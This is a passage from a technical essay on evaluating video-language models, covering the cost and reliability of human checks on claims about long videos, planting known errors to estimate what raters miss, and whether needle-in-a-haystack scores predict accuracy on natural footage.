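### What a rater has to judge

Suppose a model generates the claim "At 41:00 the cyclist brakes hard to avoid the red car." The rater opens the recording and finds a cyclist, a red car and some braking. But the cyclist slows gently, and the traffic light ahead has just changed. The claim is wrong even though most of its words match something on the screen. A log of insertions doesn't help, because the rater has to decide what counts as braking hard and why this cyclist did it.

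A claim can also be true but omit something important. If the model writes that both road users stop at the light, but not that the driver then gets out and shouts, the rater will notice the omission only by looking for things the model didn't mention. *Perception or Prejudice* (2026), a study of how models judge personality from video, gives some idea of how often this happens. In the study, 24 trained annotators checked a language model's lists of small cues in people's behaviour. They corrected or deleted 23% of the cues and added 605 that the model had missed, roughly one for every three videos. The true number of omissions is probably higher, since annotators can add only what they notice.

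### How much of the video the rater must watch

A rater checking a claim with a timestamp can go straight to one place in the video. According to Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Searching Videos as Trees*, the evidence for a question about a long video typically lasts seconds to tens of seconds, so a rater who starts in the right place needs a minute at most. But their own system, which searches a video in steps and then names the interval that supports its answer, reached an average temporal IoU of only 16.8% on CG-Bench, a benchmark of long videos with marked evidence. At that level, a rater will often open the wrong part of the video and have to search for the evidence. Zhang, Wang and colleagues also had to remove some questions from CG-Bench before using it, because the human labels left the evidence interval missing or ambiguous.

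A checker must watch an entire video to confirm that something never appears in it. Suppose there is an even chance that a 120-minute video contains one red car, which would pass at a random moment. If the checker has seen no red car after 90 minutes, there is still a 20% chance that one will appear in the last 30.

The same goes for "traffic stays light throughout", since one jam makes it false. A slightly weaker claim takes far less work to check. For "traffic is light most of the time", a rater could watch 60 ten-second clips chosen at random, ten minutes in all. If traffic is light in 57 of them, the estimate is 95% with a standard error of about 3 percentage points, which is ample support for "most of the time" but not for "throughout". A builder who controls the wording of the claims should ask for the weaker form wherever it is enough.

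A rater can check several claims in one viewing. *VideoLucy* (Zuo, Deng and colleagues, 2025) introduces EgoMem, a benchmark with 504 hand-written questions about 42 first-person recordings that average 6.33 hours. Watching every recording once takes 266 hours, or about 32 minutes per question, compared with almost 3,200 hours if a rater watched the full recording again for each question. Checking claims together only works if the rater can keep them all in mind, and EgoMem's average of twelve per recording is already a lot to remember over six hours.

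*VNU-Bench* (2026) contains questions that span several news videos on one subject. Its reviewers had timestamped transcripts, but they still had to watch every video in a group before judging any question about it. They cut the set from 4,134 questions to 2,501, both to remove errors and to select for difficulty.

Benchmark builders tend to watch a smaller share of their footage as the amount grows. *HLV-1K* (2025) has 1,009 videos with an average length of 55 minutes, or about 925 hours in total. Labelling started from extracted frames rather than the full videos, with an average of 810 frames per video, or about one every four seconds. If the frames are evenly spaced, a car that crosses the view in half a second would appear in such a sample about one time in eight. Labels made this way have the same sampling problem that the test is supposed to expose in models. They can confirm that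 something happened, but they can't rule out events between the sampled frames.

### Hours and wages

*Video-MME-v2* (2026) is among the best-documented recent efforts. Twelve annotators and 50 reviewers spent 3,300 hours on 800 videos with an average length of 10.4 minutes. That is about 139 hours of footage, so each hour of video took nearly 24 hours of work. They produced 3,200 questions, at roughly an hour each. Checking a finished claim is much quicker, because that hour includes choosing the videos, writing eight answer options per question and up to five rounds of quality checks.

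How much quicker checking is depends on the material. The checkers for *NeMo* took about a minute and a half per generated question, mostly with montages a few minutes long. *MMVU* (2025), a benchmark of specialist videos, recommended that each person write at most 10 new questions or validate at most 50 per day. Fifty validations in an eight-hour day would leave just under ten minutes for each. Annotators recorded their screens and were paid by the hour rather than per item. Hourly pay seems wise, because a rater paid per claim earns most by accepting everything.

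Machine-written drafts reduce the human work, but a lot remains. For *CineMME* (2026), a benchmark about dialogue and plot in films, people spent about 1,600 hours correcting and auditing labels proposed by software, according to the platform's logs. They spent about 850 of those hours on details such as who is speaking and when, 600 on questions that require reasoning, and 150 on a final audit.

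The 31 expert annotators of *X-Stream* (2026), a benchmark with several synchronised videos per question, earned $18 an hour. At that wage, the work on Video-MME-v2 would cost about $59,000, a ten-minute validation $3, and one full viewing of the two-hour street recording $36. Nobody would pay $36 to settle one claim about a red car unless the answer mattered a lot, which is roughly why so many claims about long videos go unchecked.

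### Where an event begins and ends

Raters may agree that a red car passes but disagree about whether it starts passing when its bumper enters the picture or when it draws level with the camera. A needle test avoids this ambiguity because the inserted clip has an exact first frame.

*Uncovering Hidden Challenges in Query-Based Video Moment Retrieval* (Otani, Nakashima and colleagues, 2020) measured how much people differ when they mark the interval a sentence describes. It used 1,000 items from Charades-STA, a dataset of short home videos, and 1,288 from ActivityNet Captions, which has longer YouTube videos. Each item pairs a sentence with a labelled interval. Five new annotators marked the interval for each sentence without knowing the original label. The table shows how often a new interval overlapped the original with a temporal IoU above 0.5. The "most typical" annotator is the one who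 agreed best with the other four.

| Who marked the interval | Charades-STA | ActivityNet Captions |
|---|---|---|
| A random annotator | 42.8% | 35.4% |
| The most typical annotator | 52.1% | 44.4% |
| 2D-TAN, a model | 39.7% | 44.8% |

A random person given the same task as the first annotator failed to match the label more than half the time. The model did about as well as the people while making little use of the video. When Otani and colleagues cut the videos into pieces and shuffled them, the model's scores barely changed, and on ActivityNet Captions 68% of its answers stayed exactly the same. It had learned from the training labels where in a video such events usually occur. People don't have that knowledge, so a low human score here doesn't show that they misunderstood the videos.

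Some of the disagreement over intervals comes from labelling habits. In *Towards Agentic Video Corpus Moment Retrieval*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) built a system that finds the right video for a description and then marks the moment. Its intervals were shorter than the labels, which often include some time before and after the action, so the researchers added two seconds to each side of every answer, a value they chose using 20 labelled examples. On a benchmark that uses the Charades-STA intervals, this raised the share of descriptions with both the right video and an IoU of at least 0.5 from 11.8% to 21.4%. The system picked the right video for 32.8% of the descriptions, so among those the share with an IoU of at least 0.5 rose from 36% to 65%.

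The margin helps because labels on that benchmark average only 8 seconds. A model that marks 3 seconds in the middle of an 8-second label gets an IoU of 3/8 and fails. With the margin, it marks 7 seconds, gets 7/8 and passes without understanding the video any better. Where the labels averaged 40 seconds, the same margin raised the score only from 22.4% to 24.9%. When Xu and colleagues had people mark moments again, those people also chose shorter intervals than the original labels.

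Dataset builders often accept modest agreement between annotators. *HD-EPIC* (2025) used at least three annotators per action for its kitchen recordings and required their average IoU with one another to reach 0.3 over a batch of ten actions. Two ten-second intervals have an IoU of 0.3 when one starts about 5.4 seconds after the other.

High agreement can also result from the checking procedure. *CineMME* reports a Cohen's kappa between 0.89 and 0.94, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, but the second person could see the first person's labels. In *Perception or Prejudice*, pairs of annotators worked independently on the same videos and agreed on 77% of verdicts. Annotators accepted about three-quarters of the cues, and two people who accept three-quarters at random would agree about 60% of the time, so kappa is only about 0.4. Behavioural cues are harder to judge than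 spoken words, so comparing the two studies doesn't isolate the effect of seeing someone else's answer. A builder who wants to know how reliable the raters are should have them work independently on at least some items.

### Errors that a second look finds

The most thorough re-annotation is *TimeLens* (2025). Annotators reviewed three widely used datasets, Charades-STA, ActivityNet Captions and QVHighlights, without seeing the original times. They looked for inaccurate intervals and for descriptions that were vague, duplicated, or fit several moments or none. A different annotator then checked each item, and batches with too many errors went back for another round. In Charades-STA, 34.9% of items had inaccurate intervals and 20.6% were near-copies of another item for the same video. Of the 9,404 items in the corrected collection, 6,463 have a new or revised description.

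Inaccurate labels explain part of the disagreement Otani and colleagues found, but probably not all of it. About 57% of their random annotators' intervals on Charades-STA missed the label. Even if all the inaccurate labels (34.9%) had caused misses, about 22% of the intervals would still have missed, presumably because people can reasonably interpret the same description differently. The comparison is rough because the two groups used different samples and standards.

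The corrections turned the ranking of models upside down. These are the shares of answers with an IoU above 0.5:

| Model | Charades-STA, original | Charades-STA, re-annotated |
|---|---|---|
| VideoChat-R1-7B | 71.7% | 30.8% |
| Time-R1-7B | 60.8% | 32.0% |
| GPT-5 | 18.3% | 42.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25.5% | 61.1% |

The original labels ranked Gemini 2.5 Pro below two much weaker models. *TimeLens* attributes the reversal to the poor quality of the old data. However, many of the descriptions are new, so the two columns also differ in their questions, and the two 7B models' scores on the original set come from those models' own papers. Xu and colleagues' finding suggests a further cause: a model trained on a dataset learns how its annotators draw boundaries and loses that advantage when someone else draws them.

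Careful checking removes most errors, but not all. Checkers for *X-Stream* received each question with a timestamp, a prefilled answer and an explanation. They watched the relevant segment, then approved the item, corrected the time or gave a reason for rejecting the question. They corrected 25.6% of the items. Accuracy after checking was 94.5%, so about one item in 18 was still wrong.

On *Video-MME-v2*, human experts chose the recorded answer 94.9% of the time. The remaining 5.1% may be mistakes by the experts or by the people who wrote the answers, and the score doesn't show which. If 5% of the recorded answers were wrong, a perfect model would score 95%, and a model that scored 97% must have matched some of the wrong answers. Differences of two or three points near the top of a human-labelled benchmark therefore mean very little. Human judgment is good evidence about natural content,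 and often the best available, but builders should report it with an error rate.

### Planting errors to estimate how many the checker misses

A builder can find out how many errors the first rater missed by re-annotating everything, but that means doing the work again. Planting known errors is faster, and it uses the needle method to test the checker. The builder adds false claims to a list that a rater or an AI checker is about to review, records them, and counts how many the rater or AI checker catches.

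Suppose a model has written several hundred claims about a set of street recordings. The builder plants 40 false ones. The rater finds 30 of them, a rate of 75%, and also finds 60 errors that the model had made itself. If both kinds are equally easy to find, those 60 are 75% of the model's errors:

estimated natural errors = natural errors found ÷ share of planted errors found = 60 ÷ (30/40) = 80.

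About 20 errors would still be in the list.

The estimate depends heavily on the words "equally easy". Let *r* be the rate at which the rater finds natural errors, relative to planted ones. The estimate is then 60 ÷ (0.75*r*):

| *r* | Natural errors found | Estimated total | Still undetected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 90% | 67 | 7 |
| 1 | 75% | 80 | 20 |
| 0.75 | 56% | 107 | 47 |
| 0.5 | 37.5% | 160 | 100 |

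If the rater finds natural errors half as often as planted ones (*r* = 0.5), 100 errors remain instead of 20. Planting more errors doesn't correct for this difference. With 40 planted errors, the find rate has a standard error of about 7 points, so even if *r* is exactly 1, the total could plausibly be anywhere from 68 to 98. With 400, the range narrows to about 76 to 85, but it is still centered on the wrong total if *r* is 0.5.

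A builder can easily plant claims that are certain to be false. To plant a wrong time, the builder moves a confirmed claim by ten minutes and quickly checks the footage at the new time. To plant a false claim of absence, the builder needs to know of only one bus in the video to write "no bus passes". The builder can also delete a confirmed event from a summary to see whether the rater notices the omission. Testing whether a rater watching for red cars would see one is harder, because the builder has to insert a car into the footage and make it look real. The builder must remove every planted error before anyone uses the list.

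It helps to estimate each kind of error separately. Suppose the 40 planted errors are 20 wrong times, of which the rater finds 19, and 20 false claims of absence, of which the rater finds 11. If 20 of the 60 natural errors found were wrong times and 40 were false claims of absence, the separate estimates are 21 and 73. They total 94, well above the 80 from the pooled rate. Twenty of each kind is a small sample, but the separate estimates show that nearly all the undetected errors are false claims of absence, which the pooled figure does not.

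Someone else must also confirm the natural errors that the rater reports. If 15 of the 60 reported errors are actually correct claims, the estimate falls from 80 to 60. This matters most for AI checkers, which tend to report many errors.

Planted errors also expose raters who aren't really checking. In *Perception or Prejudice*, quality control removed about 8% of the submitted videos because the annotators had accepted suspiciously many cues. Some annotators may have accepted more cues simply because they received better ones, but that can't explain why a rater would accept 20 planted errors out of 20.

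When two raters check the same claims independently, the overlap between their lists gives an estimate of the total number of errors without any planting. If one finds 60 errors, the other finds 50, and 40 are on both lists, then the second rater found two-thirds of the first one's errors. If that rate holds for all errors, the second rater's 50 are two-thirds of the total, which is then about 75. This estimate is usually too low, because errors that are hard for one person to see tend to be hard for the other.

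### Are planted errors as easy to find as natural ones?

The most useful evidence comes from computer code. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained CriticGPT, an OpenAI model that points out errors in ChatGPT's code, and tested it on two sets of bugs. Contractors created the first set by inserting subtle bugs into ChatGPT's code and describing each one. The second set contained ChatGPT's own bugs, which a rater had noticed during ordinary work. The inserted bugs were more severe on average and harder for people to find.

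This comparison shows that planted and natural errors can differ a lot in difficulty, but it doesn't give a value of *r* for natural errors as a whole. As McAleese and colleagues point out, the natural set contains only bugs that somebody had already caught. It leaves out the ones that everybody missed, which the estimate is meant to count. The comparison therefore doesn't establish that *r* is above 1, which would make the estimate of 80 too high.

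Another of their experiments suggests that many natural errors escape. They ran CriticGPT on answers from ChatGPT's training data that a first person had rated flawless, mostly on subjects other than code. When CriticGPT flagged a problem, a person reviewed the answer again with its critique, and in 24% of these cases agreed that the problem substantially lowered the rating. When second raters reviewed "flawless" answers without a critique, only 6% received a similarly poor rating. The two groups of answers may not be comparable, so the gap isn't an exact measure of what unaided raters miss, but it suggests that a second unaided rater will miss many of the errors the first one missed.

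The contractors had access to an AI critic and were asked to make sure that it missed each new bug in at least one of three attempts. This made the bugs subtle, as intended. A builder who plants errors this way and then tests the same AI checker on them will get a low find rate, and will overestimate how many natural errors the checker misses. If the planted errors are obvious, the builder will underestimate it. The find rate also doesn't measure false alarms, and in this study the critiques that caught more bugs also contained more invented ones. People working with CriticGPT's suggestions invented fewer problems than the model did alone.

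Airports have used planted checks for decades, under the name threat image projection. The X-ray machine's software adds a picture of a weapon or a bomb to the image of a real passenger's bag, and afterwards notifies the screener that it was a test. This gives the airport a find rate for each screener, and gives screeners practice with threats they might otherwise never see. Real bombs are so rare that an airport can hardly measure how often screeners find them, so *r* stays unknown. The planted images also make threats seem more common than they are. People searching for something tend to miss it more often when it is rare, so screeners may do better with the tests running than without them. Likewise, a rater who finds a planted error on every page will read more carefully than one who has seen nothing wrong for two hours.

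The value of *r* for claims about long video has to come from long video, because code review and baggage screening differ too much from watching video. A code reviewer in the CriticGPT study had the whole program in view and spent about 50 minutes on it, and a baggage screener sees one still image at a time. Neither task requires watching a street for two hours in case a red car comes by.

A builder can estimate *r* by having a small part of the material checked more thoroughly. Suppose several people watch a tenth of the recordings in full, compare notes and agree on 20 natural errors, of which the ordinary check had found 9. The ordinary check then caught 45% of natural errors, compared with 75% of planted ones, so *r* is 0.6 and the estimate for the whole list rises from 80 to 133. This correction is crude because it is based on only 20 errors, and any error the whole group missed would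 make the true total higher still.

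## Testing whether needle scores carry over to natural video

To estimate *r*, we compare how often a checker finds planted errors with how often it finds natural ones. We need a similar comparison for the video model, between how often it finds inserted needles and how often it is right about natural content. *Carry-over* is the extent to which the first rate, say 95%, predicts the second.

Suppose three models find 95%, 85% and 75% of the needles in a set of street recordings, and are right about 60%, 55% and 50% of claims about the original footage. The needle test ranks the models correctly, so a team could use it to choose one. But someone who wants to accept "a red car passes at 41 minutes" without having a rater check it needs to know that even the best model is wrong about 40% of claims, and that can't be inferred from a needle score of 95%. Most of the published evidence consists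 of correlations, which measure whether two sets of scores rise and fall together and can be the same whether the scores on natural video are around 90% or around 50%.

### Six versions of one model

The best evidence that needle scores carry over to natural video comes from Zhao and colleagues. They tested the six versions of their own model, trained on 16 to 128 frames per video, on VNBench and on three benchmarks with questions about real videos: MLVU, Video-MME and LongVideoBench. They calculated a correlation coefficient for each pair of benchmarks, which is 1 if the scores lie on a rising straight line and near 0 if they are unrelated.

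VNBench correlated with MLVU at 0.95, with Video-MME at 0.91 and with LongVideoBench at 0.82. The other three correlated with one another at 0.78 to 0.91, so VNBench agreed better with MLVU than any two of them agreed with each other. That's impressive for a test about fruit and subtitles in videos of at most three minutes. These are the scores behind it, in per cent:

| Frames | VNBench | MLVU | Video-MME | LongVideoBench |
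|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 23.33 | 52.53 | 49.74 | 46.78 |
| 32 | 29.93 | 54.84 | 49.96 | 47.16 |
| 48 | 34.15 | 56.22 | 52.81 | 48.75 |
| 64 | 32.59 | 57.23 | 52.59 | 47.08 |
| 96 | 37.26 | 60.97 | 53.26 | 48.60 |
| 128 | 39.70 | 61.44 | 56.11 | 51.40 |

All the columns rise from top to bottom, but they would probably do so even if finding needles had nothing to do with answering natural questions, because extra frames help with both. The number of frames correlates with scores on MLVU, Video-MME and LongVideoBench at 0.97, 0.94 and 0.86, slightly better than VNBench does in each case. A team could therefore have predicted these natural scores at least as well from the frame count alone as from a needle test.

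Comparing the changes from each row to the next is one way to remove the shared trend. From 16 to 32 frames, for example, the VNBench score rose by 6.6 points but the Video-MME score by only 0.2. Across the five steps, changes on VNBench have a correlation of 0.56 with changes on MLVU, 0.51 with those on LongVideoBench and 0.17 with those on Video-MME.

These figures are much lower, but they don't show that carry-over is weak either. With only five changes, the usual 95% confidence interval around 0.56 runs from about −0.6 to almost 1. Each change also contains the sampling error of two scores. For VNBench, which has 1,350 items, the combined error is nearly 2 points, about as large as some of the changes. Such noise pulls a correlation towards zero.

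The 0.95 correlation with MLVU has another weakness. Zhang and colleagues list MLVU among the works that developed their own needle tests, so part of the correlation may come from similarities between two needle tests.

The six rows do support a narrower claim. When a team raises one model's frame budget and its needle score improves, its score on natural questions will probably improve too, though by less. VNBench rose by 16 points overall, while the other three rose by 9, 6 and 5. Zhao and colleagues conclude only that VNBench reflects a model's ability with real videos "to a certain extent".

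### More frames, same score

LongVA is a good test of this, because it was almost perfect on needles in up to about 2,000 frames. If finding the right frame were the main difficulty in natural video, its score on Video-MME, whose videos average 17 minutes, should have kept rising as it received more of each video. Zhang and colleagues ran it with six frame budgets:

| Frames | All videos | Long videos only |
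|---|---|---|
| 8 | 47.9% | 42.1% |
| 16 | 49.7% | 43.6% |
| 32 | 51.8% | 45.4% |
| 64 | 52.4% | 45.0% |
| 128 | 52.6% | 46.2% |
| 384 | 51.8% | 46.1% |

Going from 8 to 32 frames added about four points. Going from 32 to 384 added nothing overall and less than a point on long videos, although LongVA can retrieve a picture from five times that many frames.

Perhaps 32 frames contain the evidence for most of the questions, which would fit Song and colleagues' finding that scores on natural benchmarks stop improving at some point. Or perhaps LongVA receives the evidence in the extra frames and misreads it. In either case, LongVA still gets 48% of the questions wrong, mostly for reasons that a single-picture needle test can't detect.

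LongVA did beat the other models of its size in the comparison, but its long context doesn't seem to be the main reason. Zhang and colleagues also trained a baseline without the long-context step, and it scored 49.5% with 32 frames. LongVA scored 51.8% with the same 32, so it had most of its lead before the extra frames came in. (It also encodes images differently, which may account for some of the lead.)

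VILA-1.5, which has 34 billion parameters to LongVA's 7 billion, received only eight frames per video but scored higher on Video-MME, with 59.0% overall and 50.8% on long videos. Eight frames will miss nearly every one-second needle in an hour of video, so a team choosing between the two models by a needle test would have picked LongVA despite its lower Video-MME scores.

This doesn't contradict what Zhao and colleagues found. They varied only the number of frames and trained each version for its own number. VILA-1.5 and LongVA also differ in size, training data and much else, and a bigger language model can apparently make up for many missing frames on questions like these.

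### Rankings of many different models

Testing whether needle tests can rank models in general requires many models that differ in many ways. Researchers have run such tests for text and still images.

For text, *HELMET* (2024) compared synthetic and real-world tasks across 35 models using Spearman's rank correlation, which considers only the order of the models. No synthetic task had an average correlation above 0.8 with the real-world tasks, and for the original needle test, every individual correlation was 0.8 or lower. A rank correlation of 0.8 means, very roughly, that two tasks will put a randomly chosen pair of models in the same order four times out of five. That is useful for telling good models from bad ones, but less useful for choosing between two similar models, because the tasks are most likely to rank such pairs differently.

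*HELMET* found that tasks with distracting needles around the right one reflected real-world performance better than Kamradt's test, which places a sentence in unrelated essays. Questions that a model has to answer from retrieved passages, as in the dataset HotpotQA, reflected it better still. If the same holds for video, the distractors that a builder adds to block shortcuts would also help scores carry over, but *HELMET* only tested text.

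In *MMLONGBENCH*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested 46 models on 13,331 examples that mix still images with text. One of their five task categories covers needle tasks, some from Visual Haystacks. The other four are answering questions about long documents, answering questions that need retrieved passages, learning to classify images from examples, and summarizing. The researchers conclude that performance on any single task is a weak proxy for how well a model handles long inputs overall.

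Their scores at the greatest input length, 128K tokens, contain some stark examples:

| Model | Needle tasks | Questions about long documents |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.4% | 70.4% |
| Ovis2-16B | 40.7% | 19.3% |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 38.9% | 53.8% |

The needle tasks correctly put Gemini 2.5 Pro far ahead. But they also put Ovis2-16B slightly ahead of Qwen2-VL-72B, even though Qwen2-VL-72B answered almost three times as many of the document questions correctly.

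*Cracks in the Foundation* (2026), a newer study of text models, points the other way. It reports that three measures of long-context ability "correlate closely": RULER, a set of needle-style tasks; the *HELMET* benchmark; and a measure of how well a model predicts words that depend on distant text. But *HELMET* includes several RULER tasks, so the two are bound to agree to some extent. The models were also weak ones from early in their training, and the researchers left out the *HELMET* tasks that require long answers.

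*Cracks in the Foundation* compares models that differ only in particular design choices, as Zhao and colleagues compared versions that differ only in frames. Both found strong correlations, while the two studies with dozens of unrelated models found weaker ones. A plausible reading is that a needle test is a decent guide to whether a change has helped or hurt one model's handling of long inputs, but a poor one for choosing between models from different companies.

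### Edited rooms and unedited streets

None of those comparisons isolates what insertion does to a video. The nearest to doing so is between VSI-SUPER and VSI-SUPER-WILD. VSI-SUPER consists of room tours that were joined together after teddy bears were edited into them. *Towards Spatial Supersensing in the Wild* (Gu, Xin and colleagues, 2026) introduced VSI-SUPER-WILD, a natural counterpart with no edited objects or joined clips.

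They collected 360-degree videos from YouTube of streets, shops, stations, offices and other places, and turned each into ordinary videos facing front, back, left and right. The result is 442 videos with an average length of 39 minutes, the longest over four hours. To write questions about them, they produced something close to a needle log for natural content:

1. Experts and a language model proposed objects that appear in a video.
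2. An object detector filtered the list according to how often each object appeared.
3. A segmentation model outlined the remaining objects and recorded when they were visible, while another model estimated the camera's position over time.
4. Fixed rules turned these records into questions and answers.
5. People verified the 6,980 questions, and sent faulty ones back for correction.

This log is less certain than a log of insertions. If the software misses a bicycle's first appearance because a van half hides it, the recorded answer will be wrong unless a person catches the error. But the log covers things that were in the original video.

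The models received 128 evenly spaced frames per video. In the three multiple-choice tasks, guessing scores 25%.

| Task | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 | Cambrian-S-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order in which objects appear | 42.5% | 37.6% | 40.4% |
| Order in which places appear | 63.8% | 24.9% | 25.6% |
| Direction of the camera's movement | 34.2% | 37.8% | 26.9% |
| Number of different objects | 38.2% | 32.9% | 33.8% |
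| All questions | 44.4% | 34.5% | 34.2% |

Cambrian-S ordered objects here about as accurately as it had ordered the teddy bear's locations in edited tours of up to an hour, where it scored 40% to 45%. The similar scores may well be a coincidence rather than perfect carry-over, because the edited tours test where a single object appeared, while this task tests when several objects did.

The counting scores are even harder to compare, although both benchmarks use a measure called mean relative accuracy. In VSI-SUPER Count, a model that answers 5 when the right number is 10 scores 0. In VSI-SUPER-WILD it scores 0.5, because Gu and colleagues subtract the relative error from 1. A model could therefore make the same mistakes on both and get a much higher score on the natural videos.

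Gu and colleagues also compare the two benchmarks directly by asking each multiple-choice question 24 times, once for every order of the four options. On the natural videos, models were right less often, came closer to guessing, and depended more on the position of the right option. This is good evidence that VSI-SUPER-WILD is harder, but not that the lack of editing makes it harder, because the scenes and tasks changed as well. To separate these effects, someone would have to edit objects into one set of videos, then ask the same question about the edited objects and about natural ones of similar size.

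The open models' average score fell from 35.0% on videos under ten minutes to 26.3% on those over two hours. Part of that decline may come from objects that appeared only between sampled frames. With 128 frames, the gap between frames is 18 seconds in a video of average length and two minutes in the longest. Sampling probably doesn't explain the whole decline, because a version of Cambrian-S that took in the video as a stream scored 32.9%, no better than the 33.4% it reached with 128 frames.

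The most useful result for a test builder is that both Cambrian-S-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B did much worse on questions about an object's last appearance than on questions about its first. Half of the object questions are of each type. Cambrian-S-7B scored 50.7% on first appearances and 30.0% on last ones, and Qwen3-VL-8B scored 50.2% and 30.5%. An ordinary ordering test can't reveal this weakness because each fruit appears only once, so its first appearance is also its last. Objects in natural video often reappear, as red cars do in street camera footage. A builder who cares about the latest sighting should therefore insert each needle several times and ask about the last.

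### Natural videos with marked evidence

A benchmark builder can also leave natural video unedited and label where the evidence is, which keeps the most useful part of a needle test. Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested their search system on three benchmarks of this kind, CG-Bench, Haystack-LVBench and Haystack-Ego4D. Each question comes with the interval that supports the answer. A typical question might ask what the chef in an hour-long cooking video added to the dish just before putting it in the oven. To answer it, a model has to find the moment when the dish goes into the oven and look at what happened just before. Because nothing was spliced in, the model can't find the evidence by detecting foreign frames or artificial cuts.

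Once somebody has marked the interval, a builder can do almost everything here that a needle log allows. The builder can check whether any sampled frame fell inside the interval, plot accuracy by depth, and score the model's stated times. But the builder can't move the evidence or make a thousand more items overnight, and the marks are prone to human error, like any labelled interval.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues argue that asking for the interval makes an answer verifiable and keeps a model from answering from general knowledge. It does make the answer verifiable, but the second claim seems too strong, because a model can still guess the answer and point to the wrong place. Their own system answered 36.4% of the CG-Bench questions correctly, while its intervals had an average temporal IoU of 16.8%. The best earlier agents of the type they compare it with scored 26.1% for answers and 4.3%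 for intervals. Some of the gap between the two scores comes from intervals that are roughly right but have a low IoU. Still, some of the correct answers probably came without the right evidence.

A builder can detect such questions by running each one on the evidence clip alone, on the whole video, and on the whole video with the evidence blanked out. Blanking the frames is better than cutting them because it leaves the times of everything else unchanged.

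| Evidence alone | Whole video | Evidence blanked out | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Wrong | The model found the evidence and used it |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | The model can read the evidence but loses it in the long video |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | The evidence itself is too hard for the model |
| Right or wrong | Right | Right | The question doesn't need the marked evidence |

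The builder should discard questions of the last type. Some can be answered from their wording alone; for example, people usually put cheese on a dish before it goes into the oven. Others can be answered from evidence elsewhere in the video, such as a shot of the finished dish. With four options, a lucky guess can also put a question in this row, so it's better to ask each question several times with the options reordered.

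The model used to filter questions should not be the one under test. Removing every question that a model answered correctly without the evidence leaves only questions it guessed wrong, so its score will look worse than that of a model that wasn't used for filtering. Filtering with several other models, and discarding the questions most of them can answer without the evidence, reduces the problem.

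Needle tests are meant to measure the failures in the second row of the table. If most of a model's failures on natural questions fall in that row, a test with brief, inconspicuous needles is likely to be informative about that model. Improving retrieval or the needle test won't help much if most of the failures are in the third row.

### Measuring carry-over for one's own case

Zhao and colleagues present VNBench as a complement to benchmarks of real videos, which they write "still hold irreplaceable value". A team with its own recordings can use both kinds of benchmark on a small scale, and will learn more from this than from any published correlation, which comes from other models and other footage.

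Suppose the team has several hundred hours of street recordings and wants to know how much it can rely on a model's claims about them.

1. **Draw the natural sample.** The team picks recordings at random and collects the model's claims about them, sorted by kind: presence, time, order, count, absence. Picking memorable events instead would make the task too easy. To learn what the model leaves out, the team also needs questions that people write after watching some of the footage.

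2. **Build a matching needle for each claim.** If the claim is that a red car passes at 41:00, the needle should be something of similar size that is visible for a similar time, in the same recording and a few minutes away. A fruit that fills the screen for eight seconds is no match for a car that crosses a corner of the picture in half a second. The question about the needle should also be of the same kind as the claim. Absence has no needle, so there the team asks about an object that it has left out.

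3. **Run the same model with the same settings on both.** A frame budget of 256 for one and 1,024 for the other would make the comparison worthless.

4. **Have people check the natural claims.** They should not see how the model did on the needles, and two people should check some of the claims independently, so that the team has an estimate of the raters' own errors.

5. **Compare the scores for each kind of claim.** A model may carry over well on presence and badly on counting, and a pooled figure would hide it.

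For a simple random sample, the number of claims that people have to check is

*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *m*²,

where *p* is the share of claims that are right and *m* is the margin of error at 95% confidence. The team doesn't know *p* in advance, so it uses 0.5, which gives the largest sample. A margin of 10 percentage points then takes 97 claims, and a margin of 5 points takes 385. If the team is confident that about 90% of the claims are right, 35 and 139 are enough.

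At ten minutes and $3 per claim, 97 claims take 16 hours and cost about $290, while 385 take 64 hours and cost about $1,150. These numbers apply to each kind of claim the team wants a separate figure for. Claims of absence take far longer, so it makes sense to check several in one viewing.

The formula treats the claims as independent, but claims about the same recording usually aren't. With ten claims per recording and a correlation of 0.1 between them, the team needs 1.9 times as many claims, or 185 instead of 97. If more recordings are available, it is better to use them and take fewer claims from each.

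Two models being compared should answer the same natural questions. Suppose exactly one of them is right on 77 of 385 questions. The standard error of the gap between their scores is then about √77 ÷ 385, or 2.3 points, so a gap of 5 points would be fairly convincing. If each model answered a separate set of 385 questions, the standard error could be as high as 3.6 points.

Because each natural claim has a needle near it, the team can go beyond comparing two averages. Say it has 400 pairs, with these results:

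| | Natural claim right | Natural claim wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Needle found | 240 | 120 |
| Needle missed | 12 | 28 |

The model found 90% of the needles and was right about 63% of the natural claims. It was right about 67% of the claims where it found the needle, but only 30% where it missed it. These two shares would be about equal if needle results were unrelated to results on natural content. The gap of 37 points has a standard error of about 8, so in this example needle results clearly help predict whether the model is right about natural claims.

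Needle scores don't carry over well enough to replace the raters, though. Of the 148 wrong claims, 120 were about stretches of video where the model had found the needle. The team could sensibly have raters start with the claims around missed needles, but they would still need to check the claims around found needles, because a third of those were wrong.

The 63% applies to this model, these settings and recordings like these. Between checks by people, the team can run thousands of needles on each new version of the model with little effort. A clear drop in the needle score is a good reason to investigate. A rise is harder to interpret, particularly if the developers have started training the model on needles. Before reporting that the model's claims have become more reliable, the team should have people check a fresh sample of natural video.

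## Training on inserted needles without rater labels

A developer can use a log of insertions to train a model as well as to test it. In *supervised fine-tuning*, the model learns to reproduce a written answer. In *reinforcement learning*, the model writes its own answers, a rule compares each one with the log, and training makes the better ones more likely. Neither method needs a rater, so a script can produce as many training examples as the developer's videos allow.

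Training also gives a different kind of evidence about whether skill at finding needles carries over to natural video. Correlations between benchmarks can't separate this skill from everything else that makes a model good. A developer who trains a model on needles makes one deliberate change and can then check whether the model has improved on natural video.

### Needles with written answers

Ren, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *VISTA*, made about 404,000 training examples by combining short videos that already had captions. More than half contain needles, of four types:

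| Needle | How it enters the haystack | Average length of the video |
|---|---|---|
| Temporal | A short clip goes in at a random time | 68 s |
| Two-part | A short clip is cut in two, and the parts go in at different times | 112 s |
| Spatial | A small video covers a random part of the picture | 10 s |
| Spatiotemporal | A small, short clip covers a random part of the picture at a random time | 90 s |

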